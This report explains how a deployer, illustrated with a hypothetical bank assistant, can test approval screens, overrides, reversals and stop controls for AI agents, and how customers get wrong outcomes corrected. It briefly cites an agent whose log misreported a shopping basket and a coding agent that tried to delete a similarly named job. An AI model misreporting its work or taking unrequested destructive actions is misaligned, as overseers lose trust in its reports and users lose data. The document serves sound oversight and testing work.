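The regulators' argument is strongest where review is the only safeguard or has failed a fair test. If reviewers still miss too many errors after the bank has improved their screen and given them more time, the executive should stop relying on them. She could use payment delays and lower limits instead, or take refunds away from the assistant. Review makes more sense for a small number of decisions that are hard to undo, if the reviewer can see the evidence and has enough time to read it.

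## Testing approval, override and stop controls in applications that act

An application that acts through tools can cause harm before anyone reads its output, whereas a wrong answer does no harm until somebody relies on it. For example, a wrong refund moves money as soon as the assistant issues it. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for organisations that deploy AI agents, warns that agents act so fast that oversight may not catch an unauthorised action in time.

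Steps also depend on earlier steps. Suppose a customer reports a fraudulent payment, and the assistant picks the wrong one of two payments to the same shop. It then blocks her card, files a dispute over the wrong payment and tells her the problem is being handled. Each later step follows correctly from the first, so a reviewer who sees only the dispute form may find nothing wrong. Small error rates also add up. If each of ten steps is right 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, all ten are right only 82% of the time.

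Some effects are also permanent. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by the AI company Anthropic, gives examples from the company's log of incidents with its coding agent, Claude Code. In one, a user told the agent to "cancel my job", and it tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody else.

People can limit this kind of harm by approving actions beforehand, overriding a decision, reversing an effect or stopping the application. Each of these controls can fail while the others work, so each needs its own test.

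### Whether the approval screen shows the action that will run

A reviewer might approve "Refund card fee, €80" while the payment system receives an instruction to send €80 to a different customer's account. The tester should capture the instruction and compare it, field by field, with what the screen showed, then ask several reviewers what will happen if they press "approve", including what the customer will be told and whether the bank could get the money back.

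The screen should take these details from the instruction itself, because an agent's account of its own work can be wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who had an agent order food online. The agent's log listed three items in the basket, and the participant believed it, but the basket held only two.

IMDA recommends short, clear approval requests that state the risk, instead of long logs. It cites CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, which explains complex commands in plain language, for example that a database backup will leave the original database unchanged. These explanations help a reviewer only if they are true, so a tester should check a sample of them against what the commands do.

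An approval should cover only what the reviewer saw. The tester can check this on test accounts in four ways:

- Change the amount from €80 to €180 after the approval. The payment system should refuse the refund or ask again.
- Delay an approved refund until another employee has already paid it. The customer should not get the money twice.
- Approve one refund, then have the assistant propose a similar one. It should not treat the first approval as permission for the second. CodeBuddy lets developers approve some commands permanently, but it can ask again if a later command looks riskier.
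- Log every reviewer out. IMDA recommends that the software refuse an action by default when nobody is available to approve it.

IMDA also prefers to have software enforce approval rules, because an agent may not follow rules written into a prompt. To check whether the bank's software enforces its rules, the tester can submit an unapproved €80 refund from a test account. The payment system itself should reject it.

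### Whether people refuse wrong actions

Testers can use seeded errors here too. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an unusually large test that did this. An outside firm had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in an environment built for the study. Once in each session, the firm replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran regardless of the tester's answer. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured.

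Only 143 people, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People refused only six that it missed, so combining the two would have raised the total to 943.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing permission requests with auto mode, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose. Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands they refused, so readers can't tell whether the testers recognized dangerous commands or were just cautious. Even with these weaknesses, the result is low enough to matter, because reviewers who did three times as well would still approve more than half of the dangerous commands.

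The bank should plant wrong actions at the start and end of a shift and report the two results separately, since an average would hide a decline like the one in Anthropic's study.

Approval rates from ordinary use are harder to interpret, because a high rate may only mean that most of the actions were sound. Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests, and in August 2026 it reported 97%.

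Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they examine plans more closely than single commands. That is probably part of the explanation, but people may also reject a harmless plan because they prefer a different approach, and they have less reason to do that with a single command.

### What people miss when they check an agent's work

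Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who used or checked Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. In the first study, participants could watch the agent, change its plan and take over from it. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated the child's price because it couldn't find the real one, and only three of those six participants noticed.

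The second study compared three ways of summarising what the agent had done. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, though they took longer with the list. Each summary came with different tasks, so some of the gap may reflect how hard the tasks were. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

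For the third study, the researchers built an interface that linked each requirement and assumption to the evidence for it. Twelve new participants judged some answers with this interface and some with a copy of the standard display.

| | Standard display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, of 48 | 35 | 37 |
| Average time to correctly reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
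| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants found errors faster with the new interface, but their accuracy hardly changed and they were more confident when they were wrong. The results are uncertain because there were so few participants. The 95% confidence intervals for accuracy and time both include no effect, and the interval for misplaced confidence only just excludes it.

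Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the interface may have contributed to the higher confidence by putting a green tick beside each requirement that the agent recorded as met, even when the record was false. The participants were judging finished answers, so the results apply only indirectly to approving an action before it runs. But a bank could easily make the same mistake by showing a green tick beside "customer is eligible". When the bank changes its approval screen, the tester should measure reviewers' speed and accuracy and also ask how sure they are of each decision.

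Live monitoring may be rarer than deployers assume. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly used software agents. The developers set limits for an agent before it started, planned the work with it and reviewed the result. They sometimes watched it work, but rarely closely, possibly because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly. Some noticed problems only through indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. During review, some treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done.

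The interviewees were experienced users, and 12 of them worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The interviews date from July and August 2025, so habits may have changed. Even so, a bank shouldn't assume that an employee with a live dashboard is watching it. Testers could stage a malfunction to see whether she notices.

### Asking about every action or only some

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing agents makes people worse at overseeing them. An agent's user has her own work to do and must also judge a stream of actions that arrive faster than she can follow. Approving them becomes routine and she stops paying attention, which is known as approval fatigue. Over time, she also gets less practice at the task itself and loses the skill she needs to judge the agent's work. If developers train agents on users' approvals, they may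 reward confident summaries that a tired person can skim and accept.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person must authorise while a plan is still unfolding. They also expect agents to change faster than people can adjust.

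There is better evidence for approval fatigue than for lasting loss of skill. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, as one would expect from approval fatigue. The evidence for loss of skill comes largely from studies of other kinds of automation and AI use, and a session with a coding agent is too short to show a lasting loss.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have stopped checking each action and started stepping in when something looked wrong. These figures don't show whether they stepped in at the right moments.

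Reviewers might judge each request better if an application sent them fewer. Suppose the bank's assistant takes 100,000 actions a month, of which 2,000 are costly or hard to undo, and that 2% of those and 2% of the rest are wrong. Tired reviewers refuse 10% of the wrong actions when the assistant asks about everything, but they refuse 60% of the wrong ones they see when it asks only about those 2,000. These rates are invented, though 10% is within the range that Anthropic found.

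| | Ask about every action | Ask only about costly ones |
|---|---|---|
| Approval requests | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| Minor errors stopped, of 1,960 | 196 | 0 |
| Costly errors stopped, of 40 | 4 | 24 |

The second policy stops far fewer errors in total but six times as many costly ones. It prevents more harm if a costly error is at least ten times as bad as a minor one. It also allows more time per request, since the hours needed to spend 20 seconds on each of 100,000 requests would allow more than 16 minutes on each of 2,000.

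The second policy has two main weaknesses. Minor errors now go through and stay uncorrected unless somebody finds them later, so the bank needs to check a sample of small actions and be able to reverse any errors. Small actions can also add up to a large loss, as when the assistant gives one customer a €45 refund every day. The tester should therefore try a series of small refunds as well as single refunds just above and below the limit.

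IMDA takes the selective approach, since it considers continuous human oversight of every agent workflow impractical at scale. Singapore launched the framework on 22 January 2026, according to Conventus Law, and IMDA last updated it in June. It suggests requiring human approval at four kinds of checkpoint:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare
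- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications or making payments
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
- actions for which the user has asked to give approval, such as purchases above a certain amount

The bank's €50 limit seems consistent with the framework, which elsewhere describes agents that need approval only for payments above a set amount. The second item is stricter if read literally, because it would require a person to approve every €5 refund and perhaps every chat message. The third item would help with the daily €45 refunds, because the pattern is unusual even though each payment is small.

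The framework gives the example of Dayos, a company that sorted its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. An agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must approve it. The agent does not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

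Mitchell and colleagues suggest another way to reduce the number of requests, which is to let an agent finish a logical unit of work and then show the reviewer all its changes together. At the bank, a reviewer could see a card block, a dispute and the message to the customer on one screen, which might help her notice that they concern the wrong payment. But the bank would have to hold all three until she decided, and a card block usually cannot wait. The bank might block the card at once and group only the other two.

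### Whether an override lasts

An override should still hold after the reviewer has moved on to the next case. Suppose she refuses an €80 refund that the customer isn't owed. Several things could restore the original decision:

- The assistant treats the refusal as a technical fault and submits the refund again.
- It issues two refunds of €40, each below the limit for approval.
- An overnight job copies the old decision back from another database.
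- The customer asks again the next day, and the assistant has no record of the refusal.
- Another agent reopens the case. IMDA warns that agents with different goals can conflict, as when one offers refunds to settle complaints quickly and another blocks large ones.

The tester overrides a decision on a test account and then triggers each of these events. She checks the account immediately, the next morning and after the next monthly statement. The control passes if the reviewer's decision still stands or if someone authorised to change it has done so. The log should record who decided and why, so that a colleague does not undo the decision by accident.

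An override in the middle of a task needs its own test, because later steps may still rely on the old decision. The tester lets the assistant select the wrong payment, corrects it before the assistant sends the dispute, and checks that every later form and message names the right one. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that an agent did not get back on track after a correction, so the developer had to stop it, change the prompt and start again. If the bank's assistant behaves the same way, reviewers need a way to cancel and restart the task as well as a box for typing corrections.

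Reviewers may also want to change an action instead of refusing it. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, four of the 12 participants wanted to suggest an alternative when the agent asked for approval. If the bank lets a reviewer reduce an €80 refund to €60, the tester should check that the customer receives €60 and that the assistant does not still tell her she will receive €80.

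### Which effects a reversal leaves behind

An "undo" button may restore one record and leave others changed. To check, the tester copies every relevant record on a set of test accounts, lets the assistant act, reverses the action and compares the records with the copies. Any difference is an effect that the reversal missed. The comparison should include messages and a simulated shop's account, because some effects occur outside the bank.

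The records will not show everything, so the tester also has to ask what people might have done in the meantime. The table lists some possibilities.

| Wrong action | What staff can restore | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a card | The card works again | A hotel has cancelled the customer's booking |
| Refunding €40 to the wrong customer | The bank takes the money back | She has spent it, and the correction overdraws her account |
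| Disputing a valid payment | The shop gets its money back | The shop has already stopped the customer's order |
| Telling a customer that she has no deadline | Nothing, though staff can send a correction | She has missed the deadline |

The effects of an action can accumulate, so the tester should reverse some actions after a minute, some after a day and some after a month. IMDA notes that an action may be hard to reverse once it creates further obligations, such as a contract or a sale.

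The result matters for approvals too, because deployers often let reversible actions run without approval. In auto mode, Claude Code can edit files inside a project without a further check, partly because developers can review the edits in a system that keeps earlier versions. The bank might similarly let its assistant block cards without approval because staff can unblock them. That is sensible only if staff are available to unblock a card whenever a customer needs it, including on a Sunday night.

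A deployer can also misjudge which actions are reversible. Dayos puts password resets and access requests in its fully reversible group. But if an agent gives the wrong person access to a confidential file and they read it, removing their access does not undo the disclosure.

Irreversible actions may be rare enough for a person to approve each one. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents using its models, Anthropic classified only 0.8% as irreversible. But about half of the sample came from software engineering, and one of Anthropic's own models classified each action in isolation. A bank's assistant sends messages and moves money, so its share of irreversible actions is probably higher.

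### How long the application takes to stop

Suppose the bank charged some customers a fee by mistake and has the assistant refund it, but the assistant starts working through the wrong list of customers at 12 refunds a minute. If it keeps issuing refunds for 90 seconds after an employee presses the stop button, the bank makes 12 × 1.5 = 18 more wrong refunds.

The delay may come from outside the assistant. The assistant might stop requesting refunds immediately while the payment system continues to process requests it has already accepted. The tester should therefore use the payment system's log to measure the time between pressing the stop button and the last payment, and repeat the measurement when the queue is long.

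The time before anyone presses the button usually matters more. The table adds two invented delays to the example.

| Stage | Time | Wrong refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody notices the problem | 10 minutes | 120 |
| An employee with authority decides to stop the assistant | 2 minutes | 24 |
| The last refund goes out | 90 seconds | 18 |
| Total | 13.5 minutes | 162 |

Cutting the last stage to ten seconds would prevent 16 wrong refunds, while an alarm that cut the first stage to two minutes would prevent 96. Limiting the assistant to three refunds a minute would reduce the total to about 40 even if nobody reacted faster, but it would also delay correct refunds. A test that starts with an employee ready to press the button would miss the two longer stages, so the tester should also run one in which staff don't know when the fault will begin.

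The tester should then check what happens to interrupted tasks by stopping the assistant at different points, for example after it has told a customer that a refund is on its way but before it has sent the money. Every interrupted task should end up completed, fully undone or handed to a named employee who knows what is left to do. If staff cannot tell whether a refund went out, they may pay it twice or not at all.

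Restarting can cause the same problem. The assistant might repeat the last refund because it has no record of finishing it, or continue down the wrong list from where it stopped. The tester should restart it on the test system and count any duplicate payments and any further payments from the wrong list before giving it access to a real account.

Stopping the whole assistant can also do harm. A customer who is reporting a stolen card when the assistant goes offline still needs somebody to block the card. For a catastrophic malfunction, IMDA advises organisations to consider fallback arrangements as well as shutting the agent down. The bank could have one control that pauses refunds and another that stops the assistant and sends open chats to the service centre. The tester should try both during a busy hour, when the service centre is least able to take extra chats.

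There seem to be no published measurements of how quickly deployed applications stop or how completely they reverse their actions, so the bank has to set its own thresholds. It can start from the loss it is willing to accept. If it can tolerate 24 wrong refunds and the application issues them at 12 a minute, all three stages together can take no more than two minutes. The bank probably can't rely on people to notice a fault and decide what to do in that time, so it would need software that pauses refunds automatically and lets an employee decide whether to resume.

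## Testing whether users can get a wrong outcome corrected

Staff can reverse a wrong action only if they learn of it, and they usually learn of a wrongly refused €30 refund only when the customer complains. Testers can check whether complaining works by filing test complaints and following each one to its end.

### How to run a test complaint

1. Create the wrong outcome on a test account in the live service, since a separate test system has no complaints desk behind it. It is best to make the assistant commit the mistake itself, for example by giving it an out-of-date fee schedule for that account. The employee who handles the complaint will then find a real chat log instead of an unexplained change in a database.
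2. Have two experts agree on the right outcome, and list every record that the mistake changed. Keep a copy of the account from before the mistake.
3. Recruit testers who have never worked for the bank and do not know its internal routes. Give each one only what a customer would have, such as a phone, a login and a statement with the wrong fee on it, and ask her to get the money back. Instructions that mention the complaints desk give away part of the answer.
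4. Tell staff that test complaints occur, but not when. One manager outside the complaints desk should hold the list and block any effect that would leave the bank, such as a fraud marker that other banks can see.
5. Let the tester continue until the bank corrects the outcome, refuses for good or misses a deadline fixed beforehand. She should also write down the moment at which she would have given up if this had been her own €30.
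6. Compare the account with the copy when the bank closes the case, and again after the next monthly statement.

People paid to complain keep going longer than customers do, so without the note in step 5, the test would overstate how many people the bank helps.

The table lists what to record along the way, with invented examples.

| What to record | How | A bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Count every page, menu choice, message, call and transfer | 23 steps to dispute one fee |
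| Time | Note the days until the correction and, separately, the minutes of effort | 20 days and three hours of effort for €30 |
| Repeated explanations | Count how often the tester has to describe the problem from the start | Four employees, four explanations |
| Authority | Ask the employee whether she can change the outcome herself, then check her permissions | She can only "pass this on" |
| Reasons | Show the written answer to someone new and ask what the customer could dispute | "This is in line with our policy" |
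| Linked records | Compare every listed record with the copy | The fee is back, but the penalty for the overdraft it caused is not |

*Customer outcomes in digital communication journeys* (Lending Standards Board, 2025) reports on a mystery-shopping study of British banks and lenders. One shopper's chatbot asked her to rephrase or pick from a list eight times before it offered a person. Another shopper kept checking a live chat that only opened after three and a half hours. A third reached an employee who already had her details and did not ask her to explain again.

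### Where 40 complaints end

Suppose the bank files 40 test complaints, all of them justified. Only 12 end in a full correction.

| Stage | Testers who get this far | Lost at this stage | What the loss suggests fixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a route | 34 of 40 | 6 (15%) | Put a way to complain in the chat, on statements and on notices to shops |
| Reach a person | 26 of 34 | 8 (24%) | Add a way out of the chat, and staff the queue or inbox |
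| Reach a person with authority | 20 of 26 | 6 (23%) | Let service employees make refunds, or transfer cases directly to someone who can |
| Get the right decision | 15 of 20 | 5 (25%) | Give the complaints desk the chat logs and clearer rules |
| Have it carried through all records | 12 of 15 | 3 (20%) | List the linked records for each kind of mistake and check them before closing a case |

Pass rates for individual stages can hide how few people get a full correction. At least 75% of the testers who reach each stage get through it, but 28 of the 40 do not get one.

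The stage that loses the most people is not always the best one to repair. Eight testers fail to reach a person, which is the largest number in the table. If all 34 had reached one and nothing else had changed, the bank would have made about 15.7 full corrections. If the employees with authority had decided every case correctly, it would have made 16, because that stage loses a slightly larger share of the people who reach it. That difference is too small to decide which stage to repair, so the bank should compare the cost of each repair. Giving the complaints desk access to the chat logs is probably cheaper than hiring more staff.

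The counts also don't show why cases failed, so the tester has to read the failed ones. Perhaps five of the eight who reached nobody were stuck in a chat that kept asking them to rephrase, while the other three filled in a web form and never got an answer. A button in the chat for reaching a person would help only the first five, because the web forms went to an inbox that nobody reads. The three testers who got the right decision but an incomplete correction are the easiest to overlook, because the employee thinks she has solved the problem and a real customer would probably think so too.

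In the formula for uncorrected errors, r is 20 out of 34, or 59%, and f is 12 out of 20, or 60%. The test can't measure k, the share of affected people who complain, because the bank asked all 40 testers to do so. But 15% of the testers couldn't find out how to complain even though they were determined to, so k is unlikely to be much above 85% and may be far lower.

Suppose that four of the 12 successful testers noted that they would have given up before the end. Under realistic conditions, the bank would then have helped about eight people in 40. Both results are rough estimates. Twelve out of 40 is compatible with a true success rate of about 18% to 45%. That range is narrow enough to show that recourse works badly, but too wide to show that a small repair has improved it.

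As in the tests of reviewers, the tester should also include some unjustified requests, such as a demand for the return of a fee the customer did owe, and report the results for these separately.

### Who should file the complaints

The choice of testers can change the result more than anything else in the plan. If eight of the 40 testers had no account with the bank, and six of those eight were the only testers who found no route, the overall loss at the first stage would be 15%. That average would hide a loss of 75% among people without an account.

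Older testers should vary in how comfortable and skilled they are with technology. Age UK's *Digital Done Right* (2026) argues that people of all ages fall along a spectrum of comfort and skill, so dividing them into the included and the excluded is misleading. It adds that people who once managed well online may later struggle to remember several complicated passwords or use a touchscreen. Eastern Eye reports that Citizens Advice, a British advice charity, has similar concerns about time limits and logins that need two devices. A tester who types slowly will find out whether the complaint form logs her out and deletes what she has written.

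People with disabilities may be unable to use the route a company offers for getting a wrong outcome corrected. For example, a deaf customer may not be able to use a telephone line, and a chat window may not work with a blind customer's screen reader. A tester can say once that she needs answers in large print, then check whether the next employee knows. *Access denied*, an article by the British consumer organisation Which?, describes an industry code requirement for suppliers to record customers' preferences so that customers don't have to repeat them. It finds that companies don't always follow the principles in such codes.

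Testers who speak other languages should follow a case through to the final decision letter. A customer might be able to submit a complaint in Polish through the chat, then receive a refusal in a language she can't read and never learn that she could challenge it.

Systems that require an account can block people who don't have one. HotNews.ro's *Nu am cont. Cum să mă loghez?* retells the case of an American who disputed a debt that a collection firm said they owed. The firm's phone system asked for details of an account that did not exist, and its chat told them to log in, so they could not use either one to establish that they were not a customer.

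The last group never used the application. At the bank, it includes the joint account holder whose card stops working after her husband's chat, and the shop that loses a disputed payment. The tester who plays the shop should get only the notice a real shop would receive from its own payment provider. The bank may properly refuse to discuss the customer's account with the shop, but it can still accept the shop's proof of delivery and reconsider the dispute. If employees refuse to hear the shop's case because of confidentiality, the shop has no recourse.

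Testers should belong to the group they represent wherever possible, since an employee pretending to be 80 won't have the difficulties that some 80-year-old customers have, such as forgetting a password. Eight complaints per group are too few to compare success rates, so the bank should use them to find barriers and add more complaints where it finds one.

### What tests and surveys of live services have found

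The Lending Standards Board, an independent body that oversees standards for British lenders, had 190 mystery shoppers contact ten banks and lenders by webchat. Of those who dealt with a chatbot, 59% called it unhelpful or very unhelpful. Only 54% of them felt confident about their next steps, compared with 82% of those who chatted with an employee. Shoppers felt that employees picked up signs of vulnerability only half the time, and chatbots 31% of the time.

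This study is the closest published match to the bank's test, but it probably overstates how well the services work for an average customer. On a scale of 1 to 10, 70% of the shoppers rated their confidence with technology at 10, and nobody chose less than 5. However, many of the chatbots relied on menus and pre-set answers, so the results may understate how well an assistant built on a current language model would do. The shoppers rated conversations, and the study does not report how often a bank corrected a wrong outcome.

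*Chatbots helpen klanten vaak niet verder*, by the Dutch consumer organisation Consumentenbond, describes a survey of more than 10,000 members of its panel. Of these, 71.2% got no answer or help from the chatbot, 17.7% got partial help and 10.3% got what they needed. People with a bad experience may have been keener to respond, so Consumentenbond's own check of 100 companies is perhaps stronger evidence. It found no telephone number for 23 of them, and 34 did not show customers beforehand that the chatbot could put them in touch with an employee.

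At 35 of the companies, customers could not save their conversation with the chatbot, which makes a wrong outcome harder to challenge. Moffatt could send Air Canada a screenshot, but a passenger without one would have had only their own account of what the chatbot said. Testers should try to save the chat and then see whether the complaints desk accepts the copy as evidence.

Eastern Eye reports Citizens Advice figures on people who had to deal with essential services without access to a human adviser. Besides the 14% who gave up, 44% had delays in getting their problem resolved, 49% reported stress or frustration and 27% felt powerless. The figures probably come from *Behind digital walls*, which Citizens Advice's *Our Consumer research* lists under 22 September 2026. Eastern Eye doesn't give the sample size or the same figures for people who had an adviser. Some of the delays would presumably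 have happened even with a human adviser, so 44% is not the share of people whose delays an adviser would have prevented.

Ombudsmen, who see the people that companies failed to help, describe the same problem. The Brussels Times' *Trapped in AI loop* reports a joint warning from 28 Belgian ombudsman services that people caught in automated systems often give up asserting their rights. Highly educated people and confident users also get stuck, which suggests that digital skills training would not solve the problem. Nieuws.nl's *ACM* (2026) reports that Dutch regulators have also concluded that chatbots often serve customers and citizens inadequately.

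Ofcom's *Consumers using AI to help manage their telecoms services*, a review by the British telecoms regulator, however, found limited evidence so far of systemic harm from AI in that market. Some participants were glad to avoid talking to a person, and one wanted only to know that somebody was dealing with the problem. Recourse requires a person who decides the case, but the user does not necessarily need to talk to that person.

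Companies that sell customer service software or advice also publish surveys, and they have an interest in the results. ITPro's *Your customers aren’t keen on that customer service chatbot you introduced* reports that 68% of people in a YouGov survey commissioned by the software firm Pega had little or no confidence in how businesses use generative AI with them. *People ‘Hate’ AI Customer Service Chatbots* (Small, 2026) cites a survey by Qualtrics, which sells survey software, in which nearly one in five users of AI customer service saw no benefit from it. IT-Online reports that the consultancy Gartner surveyed 3,566 customers and found that they expect the option of a human agent.

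Nearly one in five is far below the Dutch 71.2%, but the two surveys asked different people different questions, and a bank could choose whichever benchmark made it look better. None of these surveys and tests followed complaints until every record was correct, so the bank has no outside figure to compare itself with for the last two stages in the table.

### Why few complaints do not mean few errors

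Testers cannot tell how many errors occurred from the number of complaints alone. Twenty complaints could come from 40 errors if half of the affected customers complain, or from 400 errors if 5% do.

A bank can therefore reduce complaints by making it harder to complain. Of the 188 errors that got past review in the earlier example, 47 led to a complaint. If the bank moved its complaint form behind three more menus and the complaint rate fell from 25% to 10%, it would receive about 19 complaints. A dashboard would show a 60% improvement for the month, even though the assistant made as many mistakes as before.

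Complaints can also rise without any increase in errors. TechRadar's *Everyone's got a free lawyer* reports that chatbots have made it almost effortless to draft a complaint, and that British public bodies now receive more and longer ones. So when the bank's complaints double, the assistant may be making more errors, or customers may just find it easier to complain.

Even customers who know that something went wrong may stop trying to fix it. HotNews.ro describes a complaint from CFPB's *Chatbots in consumer finance*, a report by the US consumer finance regulator that predates most banks' use of generative AI. A bank customer disputed a transaction by chat, and the first agent promised to open a dispute but did not. The second agent confirmed that no dispute had been opened and made the same promise. When the customer reached a third agent two days later, they expected that agent to fail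 too. If the customer had stopped after the first promise, as many people would, the bank's records might have shown one satisfied customer and no dispute.

### What successful appeals reveal about everyone else

Deployers often know what share of complaints they uphold, but that share is a misleading estimate of their error rate. US health insurance has unusually good data on why. The data cover denials by Medicare Advantage insurers, private companies that provide public health cover mainly to people over 65. They include denials however the insurer reached the decision, so they are not specific to generative AI. Some treatments need the insurer's approval in advance, known as prior authorization.

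According to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of these denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials.

The four-in-five reversal rate covers only denials that were appealed. About 380,000 denials were reversed, which is 9.3% of the total. Nobody appealed 88.5% of denials, so the figures cannot show how many of those were mistakes. Assuming every reversal corrected a mistake, the error rate for all denials could be anywhere from about 9%, if all the unappealed denials were right, to about 98%, if all of them were wrong.

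Appealed denials are not a random sample of all denials. A doctor is more likely to appeal when the case is strong, the treatment is expensive and the records are readily available. This selection pushes the success rate of appeals above the error rate among all denials. It could instead lower the success rate if the people with the best cases were too ill or too discouraged to appeal.

A random sample avoids the problem. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), used a random sample of 250 prior authorization denials that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019. Experts reviewed the files, and the office estimated that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That year, patients and doctors appealed 7.5% of denials and won more than 80% of those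 appeals.

If the 7.5% applies to the sampled week, roughly 6% to 14% of the denials that people did not appeal broke the coverage rules. The lower figure assumes that every appealed denial was wrong, and the higher figure assumes that none was. Both are far below the success rate on appeal.

The comparison has a weakness because the inspectors and the insurers were answering different questions. The inspectors asked whether a request met the coverage rules. An appeal can also succeed because the doctor has added a missing document, in which case the first decision may have been reasonable on the evidence available. The bank should likewise record whether a complaint succeeded because of new evidence, since it can learn little about the assistant's accuracy from those that did.

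Success rates also depend heavily on the type of case. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) found that insurers overturned 95% of appealed denials of admission to skilled nursing facilities, though patients and providers had appealed only 18% of such denials. ASHE, a US society of hospital engineers, reports that insurers overturned 36% and 43% of appealed denials for two other kinds of care. If a bank pools fee complaints with fraud complaints, its overall success rate could change because the mix of complaints changed, even if its decisions on each kind got no better or worse.

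A low success rate can also be a bad sign, because it may mean that appeals are not reviewed carefully. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 the largest insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials of non-urgent requests in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid plans for people on low incomes and 43% in plans from the federal insurance marketplace. (The 67% covers fewer insurers and requests than the 80.7% for 2024, so it does not show a fall.) One possible reason for the gap is that an independent reviewer automatically checks every appeal that a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects, which gives the insurer a reason to review appeals carefully. The other plans have no such automatic check, so their lower rates may partly reflect less careful reviews.

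Test complaints help because the tester knows in advance which ones are justified. If the bank's complaints desk upholds 30% of real complaints, most complaints may be groundless, or the desk may be rejecting justified ones. If it also rejects a quarter of justified test complaints, wrongful rejections explain at least part of the low rate.

To estimate how many errors go unchallenged, the bank has to review cases that nobody contested. Suppose the assistant refuses 2,000 refunds in a month, 100 customers complain, and 70 of them are right. Experts then review a random sample of 200 of the other 1,900 refusals and find that 16, or 8%, were wrong. That implies about 150 wrong refusals that no customer challenged, about twice the 70 found through complaints. The true number could plausibly be from about 95 to 240, or higher if reviewers can't detect some mistakes from the records.

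### The cost of easy access to staff

A bank might object that if complaining becomes easy, people will complain about everything. Automation saves money because customers don't reach employees. HotNews.ro cites an estimate, which the US regulator had quoted, that a chatbot saves about 70 cents for each conversation it keeps away from staff.

Evidence supports the objection. TechRadar reports that a caseworker for a British member of parliament said about half of the emails her office receives are "some form of AI", and that one complaint to a public body ran to about 200 pages. Staff have to read such letters because they may contain a real grievance, and they have no extra budget to do so.

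How much extra work easier access creates depends on how complaints are handled once they arrive. In the earlier example, 47 customers a month complain about the bank's errors and 19 get a correction. Suppose a more visible complaint button doubles the justified complaints to 94 and attracts 300 groundless ones. If a justified complaint takes 30 minutes and a groundless one takes 10, the bank needs about 74 more staff hours a month and corrects about 19 more errors. Spending nearly four hours on each extra correction is easy to justify when the customer has had €400 stolen, but hard when the error is a €5 fee.

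If the bank also improves its later stages to match its competitor's, so that 81% of complainants get a correction instead of 40%, the same 74 hours yield about 57 extra corrections, or 1.3 hours each. Much of the staff time that easy access requires goes to conversations with employees who can't help. For example, the customer who spoke to three agents used three employees' time without getting a dispute filed.

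Sorting cases by urgency can reduce the cost further. On 30 November 2026, two Dutch regulators published draft guidance on customer service chatbots, summarised in Welingelichte Kringen's *Vastgelopen in de chatbot?*. They want every chatbot to offer a route to an employee, and questions about illness, debt, death or divorce to go straight to a person. Employees need not be available day and night, as long as customers get an answer within a reasonable time. The guidance is not binding, and the regulators are taking comments until 11 January 2027.

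For the bank, this could mean a line staffed at all hours for stolen cards and a reply within two working days for a disputed fee. The assistant could still answer simple questions first. The Lending Standards Board found that customers were much more likely to get help when a chatbot asked whether its answer had been useful and promptly offered an alternative if it hadn't. Staff would then spend time only on customers the assistant had failed to help.

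Deterring abuse is harder, because the obvious methods also deter honest customers. TechRadar reports that organisations are considering word limits and template forms to control AI-written complaints. But Belgian consumers complained to the ombudsmen about fixed forms, among other things, and 74% of the poor experiences in the British study involved chatbots that allowed only pre-set wording. A short form with a free-text box and room for evidence seems a better compromise. If the bank uses AI to summarise long complaints, the employee who decides should be able to open the original, since the summary may omit something important.

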